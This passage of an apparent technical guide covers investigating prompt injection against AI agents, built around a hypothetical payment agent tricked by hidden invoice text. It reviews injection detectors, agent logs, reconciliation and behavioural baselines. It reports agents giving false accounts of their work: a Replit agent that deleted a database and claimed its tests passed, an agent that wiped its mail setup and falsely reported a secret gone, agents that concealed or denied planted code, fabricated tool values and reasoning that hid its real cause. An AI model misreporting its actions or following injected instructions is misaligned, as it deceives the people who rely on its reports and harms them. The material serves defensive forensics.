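Some injections also lead to actions that ordinary sensors can catch. If hostile text gets a coding agent to download and run a malicious program, the malware scanner may recognise the file. A process monitor will be less help if the agent runs hundreds of harmless commands a day. If the text gets an agent to reveal a password, the attacker still has to log in with it, and from then on the attack is a conventional intrusion.

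TechInformed reports that under Microsoft's 2026 guidance, when an alert shows that credentials appeared in a model's response, investigators check ordinary cloud records for the following hour. If somebody listed the account's access keys in that time, an intruder may have used the stolen credentials. The credentials need replacing even if the records show no such listing.

Defenders catch some injections. According to the press release for CrowdStrike's report, attackers put malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations.

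### Detectors that read incoming text

The most direct way to find an injection is to look for the injected text. A detector is usually a small language model that reads each tool result before the agent does and gives it a score. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the text, or stops the task and asks a person. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

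Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Liu took simulated tasks from AgentDojo (email, travel, banking and workplace chat) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline) and ran the correct tool calls without a language model. The results contained no attacks, so they served as harmless examples. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every result that had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

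The table gives results for five of the detectors. The second column shows how often each one flagged harmless AgentDojo results at its normal setting. The other columns show how many attacks each one caught after Liu adjusted its threshold on each benchmark so that it flagged 1% of harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
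|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard had the best result of all 15 on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu found no copies of the test attacks among them, but they contained the same kinds of emails and tables as the test. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks in the τ-bench test, as short prompts instead of inside tool results, but it caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both sets of agent tasks, was trained on documents and tool results with instructions planted in them.

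False alarms can make a detector unusable. At its normal setting, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a user had changed a password, and it would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Another detector, JasperLS, flagged 93.1% of harmless results on τ-bench. A detector's false positive rate on one set of agent tasks predicted its rate on the other fairly well, so a company can learn a lot by running a detector on its own agent's past tool results.

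Long documents make false alarms more likely. Many detectors can read only a limited amount of text at once, so they split a document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window scores too high. The risk of a false alarm grows with each window in the same way that an attacker's chance of success grows with each independent attempt. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows, where a false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. A detector that works well on one-page invoices could flag nearly every long contract unless someone raises the threshold.

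Liu's attacks came from fixed public collections, so the detection rates are upper limits on what to expect against an attacker who adapts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material. Most of its 38,675 attacked web pages contain injections that a working browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each page has a clean twin that is identical except for the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the type of page.

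They asked 16 general-purpose and specialised models to pick out the attacks. When the models read the pages' HTML code, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3% of the clean pages, and its accuracy implies it caught about 96% of the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of the clean pages but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks. A much smaller detector that Chen and colleagues trained on similar pairs flagged 1.35% of the clean pages and caught about 98% of the attacks.

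These detection rates are probably still too high. The researchers built the collection from pages that an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, and kept those that a panel of three language models judged to be attacks. This process might have missed an injection as well disguised as the EchoLeak email.

### PVDetector

Another approach is to look inside the model reading the text. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the idea that a model may register that a request breaks its rules even when an attack gets it to comply. In one example, a recipe assistant had been told to refuse other topics. After an attacker told it that its mission was complete, it gave a reason to recycle but also said that recycling was outside its scope.

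To set up PVDetector, the researchers give the model 30 pairs of requests, each with one allowed and one forbidden request. At each layer, they record the hidden state *h*, a list of numbers that represents the text the model has processed so far. They subtract the allowed request's numbers from the forbidden one's and average the differences over all the pairs to get a direction, *v*, that roughly represents breaking the model's rules. The score for a new request is *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖, which measures how far its hidden state points in that direction. PVDetector combines the scores from the most informative layers and flags the request if the total is above a threshold.

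In the main tests, on the recipe assistant with three models, PVDetector missed no more than 0.33% of any type of attack and flagged between 0.34% and 2.68% of legitimate requests. It also caught every attack in a small test where the attacker knew how it worked and tried to lower the score. It did worse when the researchers reused a direction from a different assistant. In one such test it missed 26.67% of attacks, which suggests that each agent needs its own set-up.

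These results are impressive, but they address a different problem from Marlow Paper's. The attacks were requests from users who wanted a specialised assistant to go beyond its role, and the models were small and openly available. The main tests didn't cover instructions hidden in a document the agent had a good reason to read. Changing a supplier's bank details is part of the payment agent's job, so a forged notice might produce little sign inside the model that a rule is being broken. PVDetector also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

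### An attempted injection may not have worked

If a detector had correctly flagged Marlow Paper's invoice, the responder would know that somebody had tried to attack the agent, but not whether the agent had acted on the text. In Brodt and colleagues' account, hostile text gains entry once it is in the context, but it may achieve nothing further if the model refuses to act on it. The model is less likely to refuse when the text asks for something the agent often does anyway, such as updating a record.

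In one of PVDetector's own tests, 300 requests told a recipe assistant running on the model Qwen2.5 14B to ignore its instructions. PVDetector flagged all 300, but only two got the assistant to answer, so a responder who counted every flag as a successful attack would have greatly overestimated the number of successes.

Injections from real websites also rarely succeed as written. When Chen and colleagues replayed 1,024 of them unchanged against seven models, the injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. After software rewrote them in response to each failure, they succeeded in 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% against Kimi K2. A flag on a crude, widely copied injection is therefore weaker evidence of a compromise than a flag on one tailored to the agent.

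A model may follow an injection even if it can recognise it as an attack. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on attacked pages and, separately, asked the same models whether the pages contained an attack. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection in the separate test. So even if a responder shows the invoice to the agent's model and it identifies the white line as an attack, the agent may still have followed it.

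Measured success rates also depend on what counts as success. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages in that experiment, but unchanged injections met the attacker's goal in only 2.05% of tasks in the other one. The experiments used different samples and different tests. In the first, another model judged whether the response followed the injection, while the second required a check that the attacker's goal had been met. An agent can presumably follow part of an instruction without giving the attacker anything useful.

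In Microsoft's records, the XPIADetected field indicates that a resource contained a suspected injection, but no corresponding field shows whether Copilot followed it. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's 2026 guidance treats a positive jailbreak flag as a potential sign of an attack, not confirmation of one. Microsoft (2026) advises investigators to establish who used the system, when, and what it accessed, and then to weigh any alerts against that activity.

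For example, suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a year, 20 of them poisoned, and its detector catches 82% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag about 16 poisoned invoices and 100 harmless ones each year. If it only logs the invoices it flags, without blocking them, and 1% of poisoned invoices succeed, a flagged invoice would lead to a successful attack about once every six years.

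A flag is much stronger evidence that an injection caused the harm when the hidden text matches what happened. If the white line contained the account number that ended up in Marlow Paper's record, coincidence would be hard to believe. If it instead contained an instruction to email out a list of customers, which the agent never did, the company would have evidence of a real attack in the same week as the loss. The bug in the search tool could still have changed the bank details.

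## What an agent's own logs can and cannot prove

If responders find the white line in Marlow Paper's invoice, they still need to know whether the agent acted on it. They can look first in the agent's own log, which covers everything the agent and the software running it write down, including the agent's stated reasons. Arthur's *Incident Response and Forensics for AI Agent Security Events* (2026), from a company that sells monitoring for agents, recommends starting with the trace, a linked record of every step in a run. According to Arthur, a system log shows only that the agent called a tool, while the trace "tells you why the agent decided to call it". A trace can contain a reason, but how far responders can trust that reason depends partly on who wrote it.

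### Who writes each record

| Record | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standing instructions, the user's request, saved notes and earlier tool results | The agent's software, which assembles text by the company, its employees, tool developers and outsiders |
| Model output | Replies and requests for tool calls | The model |
| Stated reasoning | The steps the model writes out before it acts | The model, though the provider may pass on only a summary |
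| Tool call entry | The tool, its arguments, the time and the agent's identity | The agent's software, which copies the model's request |
| Tool result | Whatever the tool returned, such as the text of an invoice | The tool, which often passes on an outsider's words |
| Final report | A message to the user about what the agent did | The model |

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) treats the list of tool calls as a different kind of evidence from the agent's plan and final report. The software records each call as it happens, whereas the model writes the plan and the report. Responders can normally rely on the tool call entries to show which tool the payment agent requested and when. They may also be able to check whether the provider switched models. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard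 for how software records its activity, recommends logging both the model requested and the model that answered.

The stated reasoning and the final report come from the model whose behaviour is in question, so they need support from elsewhere.

### The payment agent's log after an injection

Suppose the company's software keeps the result of each tool call and the model's stated reason. After the agent followed the white line, its log would contain something like this:

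| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 10:42 |
| Identity | Payment agent, valid session |
| Tool | Update supplier record (permitted) |
| Arguments | Marlow Paper's supplier number, new account number |
| Result | Success |
| Stated reason | New bank details received from supplier. Updating the record before payment. |

The stated reason is wrong, because the details came from a thief, but nothing in the entry shows this. The same entry would fit the two malfunctions, in which the details came from Marlow Plastics or from Marlow Paper's old template. In all three cases, the reason is one a conscientious clerk might give.

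### Why a consistent log proves little

The general argument has four steps:

1. The agent's own log contains what the agent did and what it said about it.
2. A compromised agent does what the attacker wants, and it may say what the attacker wants too.
3. An agent that is working normally does its job and describes it.
4. The description will therefore tend to match the actions in both cases, so a match doesn't help to tell them apart.

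The same point holds for a malfunction, since an agent that makes a mistake will usually describe the mistaken action as if it were correct. In terms of probability, reading the log multiplies the odds of an attack by

P(log entry | attack) / P(log entry | no attack).

An entry that is about equally likely after an attack or a malfunction gives a ratio close to 1. In the earlier example of ten successful injections and two malfunctions a year, the odds that an attacker caused a wrongful change are five to one before anyone opens the log, and reading the entry above leaves them about the same.

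A compromised agent's own report can be useful evidence if it gives something away. An attacker may specify the action without thinking about how the agent will explain it, and the agent may then mention that a document told it to make the change. But an attacker can also try to keep the agent from revealing the attack. In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one set of judging criteria concerned a malicious instruction hidden in a comment in a software build file. To succeed, the contestant had to get the agent to treat the instruction as ordinary troubleshooting guidance and express no concern about it. The judges looked only at the agent's last tool calls and reply, not its reasoning. Many of the competition's successful attacks would therefore have looked normal in the agent's final report, although the reasoning may have contained a clue.

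### What a log of the whole context would add

However, a log of the agent's entire context would contain the thief's text, so responders wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account of itself. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research system that keeps this kind of log. It uses an extension the agent cannot see to record the complete context before each call to the model, along with every tool definition, tool call and change to the agent's memory. With this log, responders could read the white line as the model received it, or find the session in which a false note entered the agent's memory.

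For prompt injection, the objection is largely right. A complete context is probably the most useful record a company can keep, because it includes the model's input as well as its output. But it doesn't prove that hostile text caused the action, and a context with no obvious hostile text doesn't rule out a forged notice or a backdoor.

Some attacks on agents use no hostile text. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave agents a simple data processing task in a folder containing a planted file with the same name as a standard Python module. When the agent's program tried to load the module, Python could load the planted file instead. The file ran extra code and then loaded the real module, so the task continued as usual.

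The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models. In 59 of those 62 trials, the agent had displayed the file's contents before the code first ran, so a full log would have included them. In the other three, the agent had not displayed them, and its context at that point presumably contained no sign of the attack.

### Missing entries

Many logs don't include the context. OpenTelemetry advises software not to record instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With these defaults, the payment agent's log would show that the agent had called the update tool, but not which supplier it changed, the new account number or the contents of the invoice. For companies with a lot of data or strict privacy needs, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in separate storage with its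 own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes similar defaults. Tracing is off by default. When it is on, the traces leave out prompt text and the details and content of tool calls unless three further settings are also on. Even with those settings, Claude Code doesn't record a tool's output if the call raises an error or the agent reads an image or a PDF. A company whose invoices arrive as PDFs could turn on all three and still have no copy of the white line in the recorded tool output. A code repository can also switch off log export unless the company's own settings prevent it, so outside material may reduce what the company records.

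These defaults help protect sensitive data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose private messages and credentials to developers and auditors who don't need them. Companies also delete records early to save money and protect privacy. According to *When the AI lies to its own logs*, an essay on investigating AI incidents, relevant data often expires after 7 to 30 days. If a thief planted a false note in the payment agent's memory three weeks before the payment, the note could easily outlast the record of how it got there.

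The 2025 Copilot flaw left gaps in Microsoft's audit log that customers had not chosen. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log could omit the file. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Copilot still created a log entry in these cases, but the entry was empty. This could happen without an attacker. Pistachio's researcher first found the problem by accident, while trying to trigger log entries for a product test, and concluded that the same thing had probably happened at many other companies.

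Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the flaw a year earlier. Microsoft classed it as "important" but did not give it a public vulnerability number, on the grounds that customers didn't need to install anything. On 14 August 2025, Microsoft told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. The fix stopped new gaps from appearing but did not restore the missing entries. An investigator who later searched the July log would have had no warning that the agent might have read files the log didn't list.

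### False reports of success

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to posts quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, the agent also claimed that the software had passed its unit tests (small automatic checks). Lemkin discovered that this was false when a batch process failed. The agent had also generated 4,000 fictional users, according to a Cybernews report in the AI Incident Database.

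Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back, but he recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development and live databases. Most of the other details come from Lemkin. He said the agent later admitted that it had lied, but the same model generated that admission, so it is no better as evidence than the agent's earlier claims. None of these accounts mentions an attacker, so a false report from an agent isn't in itself a sign of compromise.

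*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes false reports by AI agents during a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, files and persistent memory. One researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it wiped the email set-up on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in an account of the episode that it published the next day.

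Yang and colleagues measured how often agents' final reports left out a security problem. Of the 62 trials in which the planted code ran, 49 ended without a report that mentioned the problem. In three of the 13 reports that did, the agent denied that the code had run. In one of those three trials, a monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded the code running 19 times.

Summaries normally leave things out, however. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls and found that the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. The share was much the same whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so a gap in the report is weak evidence that anything went wrong. They also found that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. If this applies to the payment agent, its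 report will be least reliable when it does something unusual.

Some false reports begin with a tool failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined agents whose tools had failed. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value or invented a reason for not giving one. This happened mostly when the tool's response showed no sign of failure, and agents that received a clear error message reported it honestly. After a false report, it is therefore worth checking what the tool returned before blaming the model or an attacker.

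### Stated reasons and real causes

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. These steps do not always show how the model reached its decision. Researchers test how faithful the reasoning is by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

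Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether it matters where a cue comes from. They gave 15 openly available models questions with cues about the user's preferences, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, and placed identically worded cues either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Among answers that followed the cue, they counted how many came with reasoning that stated a decision to follow it.

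The share was lower for tool outputs in all 15 models, by anywhere from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference. Gema and colleagues also asked other models to read the transcripts and detect when an answer had followed a cue. Seeing the reasoning gave GPT-5.6 Luna a detectable advantage only when the cue was in the user's message.

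Indirect prompt injections also arrive in tool outputs, so these results suggest that the payment agent's reasoning may not mention the white line. They don't measure that case directly, because the cues were preferences rather than commands, the models were answering questions rather than taking actions, and another language model judged the reasoning.

A model can also give a plausible reason for its behaviour instead of the real one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a thought into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that led it to leave Einstein out of a list. When they asked about the omission, the model gave scholarly explanations, such as a focus on the 20th century. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning before replying that it could not reveal the bias and needed a "rational, defensible explanation". This concealment could not be seen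 from the reply alone, which is a good reason to keep both the reasoning and the reply.

There is often little reasoning to keep. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the logs held summaries. A stated reason is still a useful lead. If the payment agent's reasoning mentions a notice at the foot of an invoice, responders should read that notice, though it could be the cause even if the reasoning never mentions it.

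### Altered logs

An agent that can write to its own log can also change it. *When the AI lies to its own logs* points out that an injected instruction could tell the agent to suppress or falsify records, and calls such a log an "untrusted witness". An agent may also reach logs by breaking into the system that holds them. In June 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests obtained administrator credentials for an internal server that supplied software packages. Such access may let an agent change the system's logs.

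Some agents can edit their own records by design. Those in *Agents of Chaos*, for example, could change the ordinary files that held their instructions, long-term memory and daily notes. A responder who read the files after an incident would see the latest versions, which may differ from what the agent had in its context at the time.

Agents can also destroy evidence while doing something else. The planted code in Yang and colleagues' experiment left a marker file each time it ran. By the end of their trials, agents had deleted the marker in six of the 62 cases and overwritten it in four. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it with a summary of its task. Anyone who inspected only the final state of the folder could have missed the attack, though deleting or overwriting the marker doesn't show that the agent was hiding anything.

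### Records the agent cannot write

An independent record comes from a system that the agent can't write to or influence. One source is a tool gateway, a separate server that passes the agent's requests to its tools and returns their results. If the gateway stores a copy of each request and result, the company can see both the account number the payment agent sent and the text of the invoice it received. The gateway doesn't record anything the agent does by another route, such as running a program on its own machine.

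The operating system can record actions that an agent's own log leaves out. *AgentSpy* (2026) records an agent's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. The agent's log may list a single command and its error message, while the system calls cover everything that command did. They don't include the agent's instructions, though, so a malicious script and a normal one can look much the same.

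Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine the two kinds of information. Their tool uses eBPF, a technology that lets small, checked programs run inside the core of the Linux operating system. It captures the agent's exchanges with its model at the point where the machine encrypts or decrypts them, and separately records the programs that run, the files they open and the connections they make. It then links each model output to the actions that follow, using three clues:

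- which program started which
- whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the output
- whether a file name, web address or command appears in both

In one test, AgentSight monitored a coding agent that had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got it to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed those to a second language model, which judged an attack very likely because the actions didn't fit the agent's task. Monitoring slowed the agent's work by 2.9% on average.

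This is one staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues give no false positive rate. An attacker could also try to inject instructions into the second model, since it reads the hostile text. The record is more useful than the model's verdict because it contains both the hidden prompt and what the agent did next. It is independent of the agent only while the agent lacks the administrator rights to switch the monitor off.

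The systems that receive the agent's requests also keep logs. The supplier database can record each change, the email server each message and the bank each payment. These logs are usually the best evidence of what happened, but each covers only part of it. *EnvOS* (2026) gives the example of a web server's log, which can show that the server returned a page but not that the agent's software passed the page to the model. Even proof that the model received the page doesn't establish that the model used it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not whose request authorised the recipient.

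Sending a log to another system doesn't always make it independent. According to Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agents, the software that exports the records runs inside the agent's own virtual machine. If a company using Cowork restricts network access and has not approved the destination, the records are lost without warning. The agent may be unable to change records that have already arrived, but whether they are complete depends on the machine it works on.

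### Matching the agent's log to other records

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's log with independent records, entry by entry. Yang and colleagues used a simple version, counting the planted code as having run only if there was evidence of it in both the outside file monitor's records and the agent's command history. This corrected one case in which the code never ran, but the agent had saved its own report where the marker file would have appeared.

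Suppose the payment agent's company had a gateway on the Tuesday of the theft. The responders collect that day's logs from the agent, the gateway, the supplier database and the email server. They correct for any differences between the clocks, pair the entries by tool call ID, and compare the arguments and results. The agent's log has 40 calls and the gateway's has 41. Of these, 39 appear in both logs, one appears only in the agent's, and two appear only in the gateway's.

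The call that the gateway never received was an email to the finance manager about the new bank details. In its final report, the agent described the email as sent, but the email server has no record of it. The connection had failed without an error message, and the model had treated the call as successful.

One of the two extra calls at the gateway was a search that the software retried after a timeout without logging the retry. The other was a request for the full list of suppliers. Nothing in the agent's log corresponds to it, so the responders need to find out which program on which machine made it.

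The table sorts the main kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the agent's log | A failed call, or a false entry | Errors at the gateway, and the current state of the receiving system |
| Only in an independent record | A logging gap, an automatic retry, a deleted entry, or someone else using the agent's credentials | The program and machine that made the call |
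| In both, with different arguments or results | A software bug, or an altered entry | The model's original output and the gateway's copy |
| Calls match, but the final report contradicts them | An omission, a mistaken assumption, or an instruction to conceal | The tool results in the model's context |

Every mismatch here could have an innocent explanation, and the harmful action may not produce a mismatch at all. The change to Marlow Paper's bank account is among the 39 matching calls, because the model requested it, the gateway forwarded it and the database carried it out. Reconciliation confirms that the change happened as the agent's log describes, but it doesn't show who caused it.

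The gateway's copies of the tool results can still narrow the possibilities. If the agent searched for Marlow Plastics and the tool returned Marlow Paper's supplier number, the search tool has a bug. If the invoice contains the white line, the responders can see it without relying on the agent's log. If they find an old template with no hidden text, a bad choice by the model becomes a more likely explanation, although the agent could also have been following a note in its memory.

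### Hash-chained logs

A company can make later changes to a log detectable by chaining its entries together. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a hash-chained log, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and ‖ means joining the two. If somebody edits entry 12 to hide the thief's account number, its fingerprint no longer matches. Correcting that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 13, and each further correction breaks the next link, up to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle or reordering entries also breaks the chain.

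Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 12 onwards. To detect this, the company has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a system that neither the agent nor an intruder can write to. With hourly copies, the company can detect changes to anything older than the last copy, but somebody could still rewrite or delete the entries made since then.

Hash chains can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If Ash had written in such a log that the secret was gone, every fingerprint would have been valid even though the email was still in the mailbox. Copilot's empty entries would have passed the same check, as would the payment agent's claim that its new bank details came from the supplier. If a company can protect only one log this way, the gateway's is a better choice than the agent's, because its entries are more likely to be true when written.

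## Building an independent baseline of an agent's behaviour

The gateway's log shows that the payment agent changed Marlow Paper's bank account on a Tuesday. To judge whether that was unusual, the responders need to know what the agent does on other days. If it changes bank details 40 times a week, one more change is unremarkable, but if it has done so only twice in 1,000 invoices, this is the first entry to investigate. A behavioural baseline describes how an agent normally acts on a given kind of task, so that responders can compare this with what it did during the incident.

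### Why the standard has to come from elsewhere

An agent's own description of its normal behaviour has the same weakness as its stated reasons, since both come from the model under investigation.

Comparing an agent's actions with its plan can miss the attack, though the plan looks more promising as a baseline because the model writes it before acting. An agent that reads the invoice before it plans can include the thief's update in the plan, and its actions would then match.

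A baseline is independent of the agent if it meets three conditions:

1. A system outside the agent recorded the runs.
2. The runs took place before the incident.
3. The agent cannot change the stored baseline.

The baseline and the incident record are easier to compare if both come from the same outside source, such as the tool gateway. If the baseline came from the agent's own log and the incident record from the gateway, every automatic retry that the agent's software didn't log would look abnormal.

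Runs from after the incident make a poor baseline because the agent may have changed. Somebody may have edited its instructions, or the provider may have switched models. Responders who choose the comparison runs afterwards also know which action they are trying to explain, and may pick runs that make it look strange or ordinary. They can still calculate the baseline after the incident if the records predate it. If the thief planted a false note in the agent's memory three weeks before the payment, those three weeks are part of the incident, and runs from that period could contaminate the baseline.

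The third condition covers anything that affects the comparison, such as the list of permitted tools and the threshold for an alert. An agent that could edit these settings might loosen them because an attacker told it to, or while trying to clear an error message. Using a copy stored on a system where the agent has no account avoids both problems.

### From user accounts to agents

For decades, security teams have compared activity with a record of normal behaviour. In 1987, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection based on the idea that somebody who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use it abnormally. A detector built on this model keeps a profile of each user's past activity. It checks each new audit record against the matching profile, reports anything unusual and updates the profile when necessary. The model doesn't depend on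 a particular type of computer, weakness or intrusion, so it can in principle detect attacks that nobody has seen before.

Denning's audit records came from the computer, not its users. But an agent's own software may write its log, so a baseline for an agent needs the first condition.

Los Alamos National Laboratory adopted such methods early. In *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, Vaccaro explains that activity inconsistent with routine may indicate an intruder, a serious human error or malicious behaviour by a legitimate user. So even early anomaly detection was meant to find mistakes as well as attacks.

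Companies now monitor software accounts as well as people. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a service account, which belongs to a program and might run a scheduled backup. It does much the same thing every time, so its baseline can be very simple. An agent's behaviour is harder to describe because the agent can choose steps that nobody specified and use systems that the person who assigned the task never touches directly.

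### What goes into the baseline

A useful baseline describes several features of a run. The table gives examples for the payment agent when its task is to pay an invoice.

| Feature | Normal | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Open the invoice, look up the supplier, schedule the payment | Update a supplier's record |
| Order of tools | Looks up the supplier before scheduling the payment | Schedules the payment first |
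| Arguments | An account the company has paid before | An account the company has never paid |
| Destinations | The supplier database, the bank and staff email addresses | An outside email address |
| Data volume | One supplier's record per invoice | The full list of suppliers |
| Timing | Weekday mornings, a few seconds between calls | A payment at three in the morning |

Different agents need different measurements. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, suggests tracking outgoing email and retrievals across customers for a customer support agent, but commands and the rate of code changes for a coding agent. It warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, and recommends establishing a baseline for each agent during normal operation.

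An agent can also have several jobs. Suppose the payment agent pays invoices, updates suppliers' details when staff ask, and answers questions about late payments. Changing a bank account is routine when it updates suppliers' details but rare when it pays invoices. A single baseline for all three jobs would make the update prompted by the white line look fairly ordinary, so the company should group past runs by task and compare each new run with its own group.

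The task label must come from somewhere other than the agent. If the agent labels its own runs, an injected instruction could make it record the job as "update supplier details", and the run would be compared with the wrong group. A safer source is the employee's original request, stored at the gateway before the agent reads any invoices. Pogorelec notes that a security team may also need to know whose permissions the agent used.

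Sometimes the security team can't tell which agent to compare with a baseline. One security chief in Pogorelec's article described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent caused it, especially if another process created that agent for a single job. Such agents don't exist long enough to have a history, so the baseline has to be built for each type of job.

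### Learned and declared baselines

A company can learn a baseline from records of past runs, or it can declare one by writing down what the agent is allowed to do. For the payment agent, a learned baseline might show that in two of 1,000 cases the agent updated a supplier's record after opening an invoice. A declared baseline might include a rule that the agent must not change bank details unless an employee has phoned the supplier.

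Another Los Alamos system used rules, set in advance, for what activity was acceptable. In *NADIR*, Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues describe software that summarised the activity of each user, and of the whole network, in weekly profiles. It then compared those profiles with rules that experts had written to define the laboratory's security policy.

Declared rules work from an agent's first day, when there are no past runs to learn from, and anyone can read them, but somebody has to think of every rule. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraceAegis* that writing comprehensive rules for agents takes a lot of manual effort and still leaves gaps that attacks can get through.

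A learned baseline can reveal changes that nobody thought to forbid, but it treats whatever was common as normal. If a careless instruction had led the payment agent to overwrite bank details every week for a year, a learned baseline would count this as routine, whereas the rule about phoning the supplier would have flagged the first case. A learned baseline might also flag a legitimate task that the agent does once a year and that a declared baseline would allow.

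A broken rule is also more useful for applying the October 2026 definition of a control incident, which depends on whether the agent compromised the operator's policies or controls. A departure from a learned baseline shows only that the action was unusual. A company that can afford both should probably use written rules for the few actions that could do serious harm and a learned baseline for the rest.

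### Scoring a run

A simple learned baseline estimates the probability of each step, given the previous step and the task. Suppose that after opening an invoice in 1,000 past cases, the payment agent's next step was to look up the supplier in 800 cases and to update a supplier's record in two. The estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.002. Denning's model included a similar method, which treated an event as abnormal if it was too unlikely to follow the previous one.

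To score a whole run, take minus the natural logarithm of each step's probability and average the results:

score = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *T*)

Here *n* is the number of steps, *s*ᵢ is the current step, *s*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous step and *T* is the task. The first step has no predecessor, so its probability depends only on the task. The less likely a step is, the more it adds to the score. Dividing by *n* makes it easier to compare runs of different lengths.

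On a normal day, the payment agent opens the invoice, looks up the supplier and schedules the payment. If these steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, then:

score = (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.105) / 3 ≈ 0.14

Now suppose the white line gets the agent to update the supplier's record instead of looking it up. The middle step has a probability of 0.002, and for simplicity the last step still has a probability of 0.9:

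score = (0.105 + 6.215 + 0.105) / 3 ≈ 2.14

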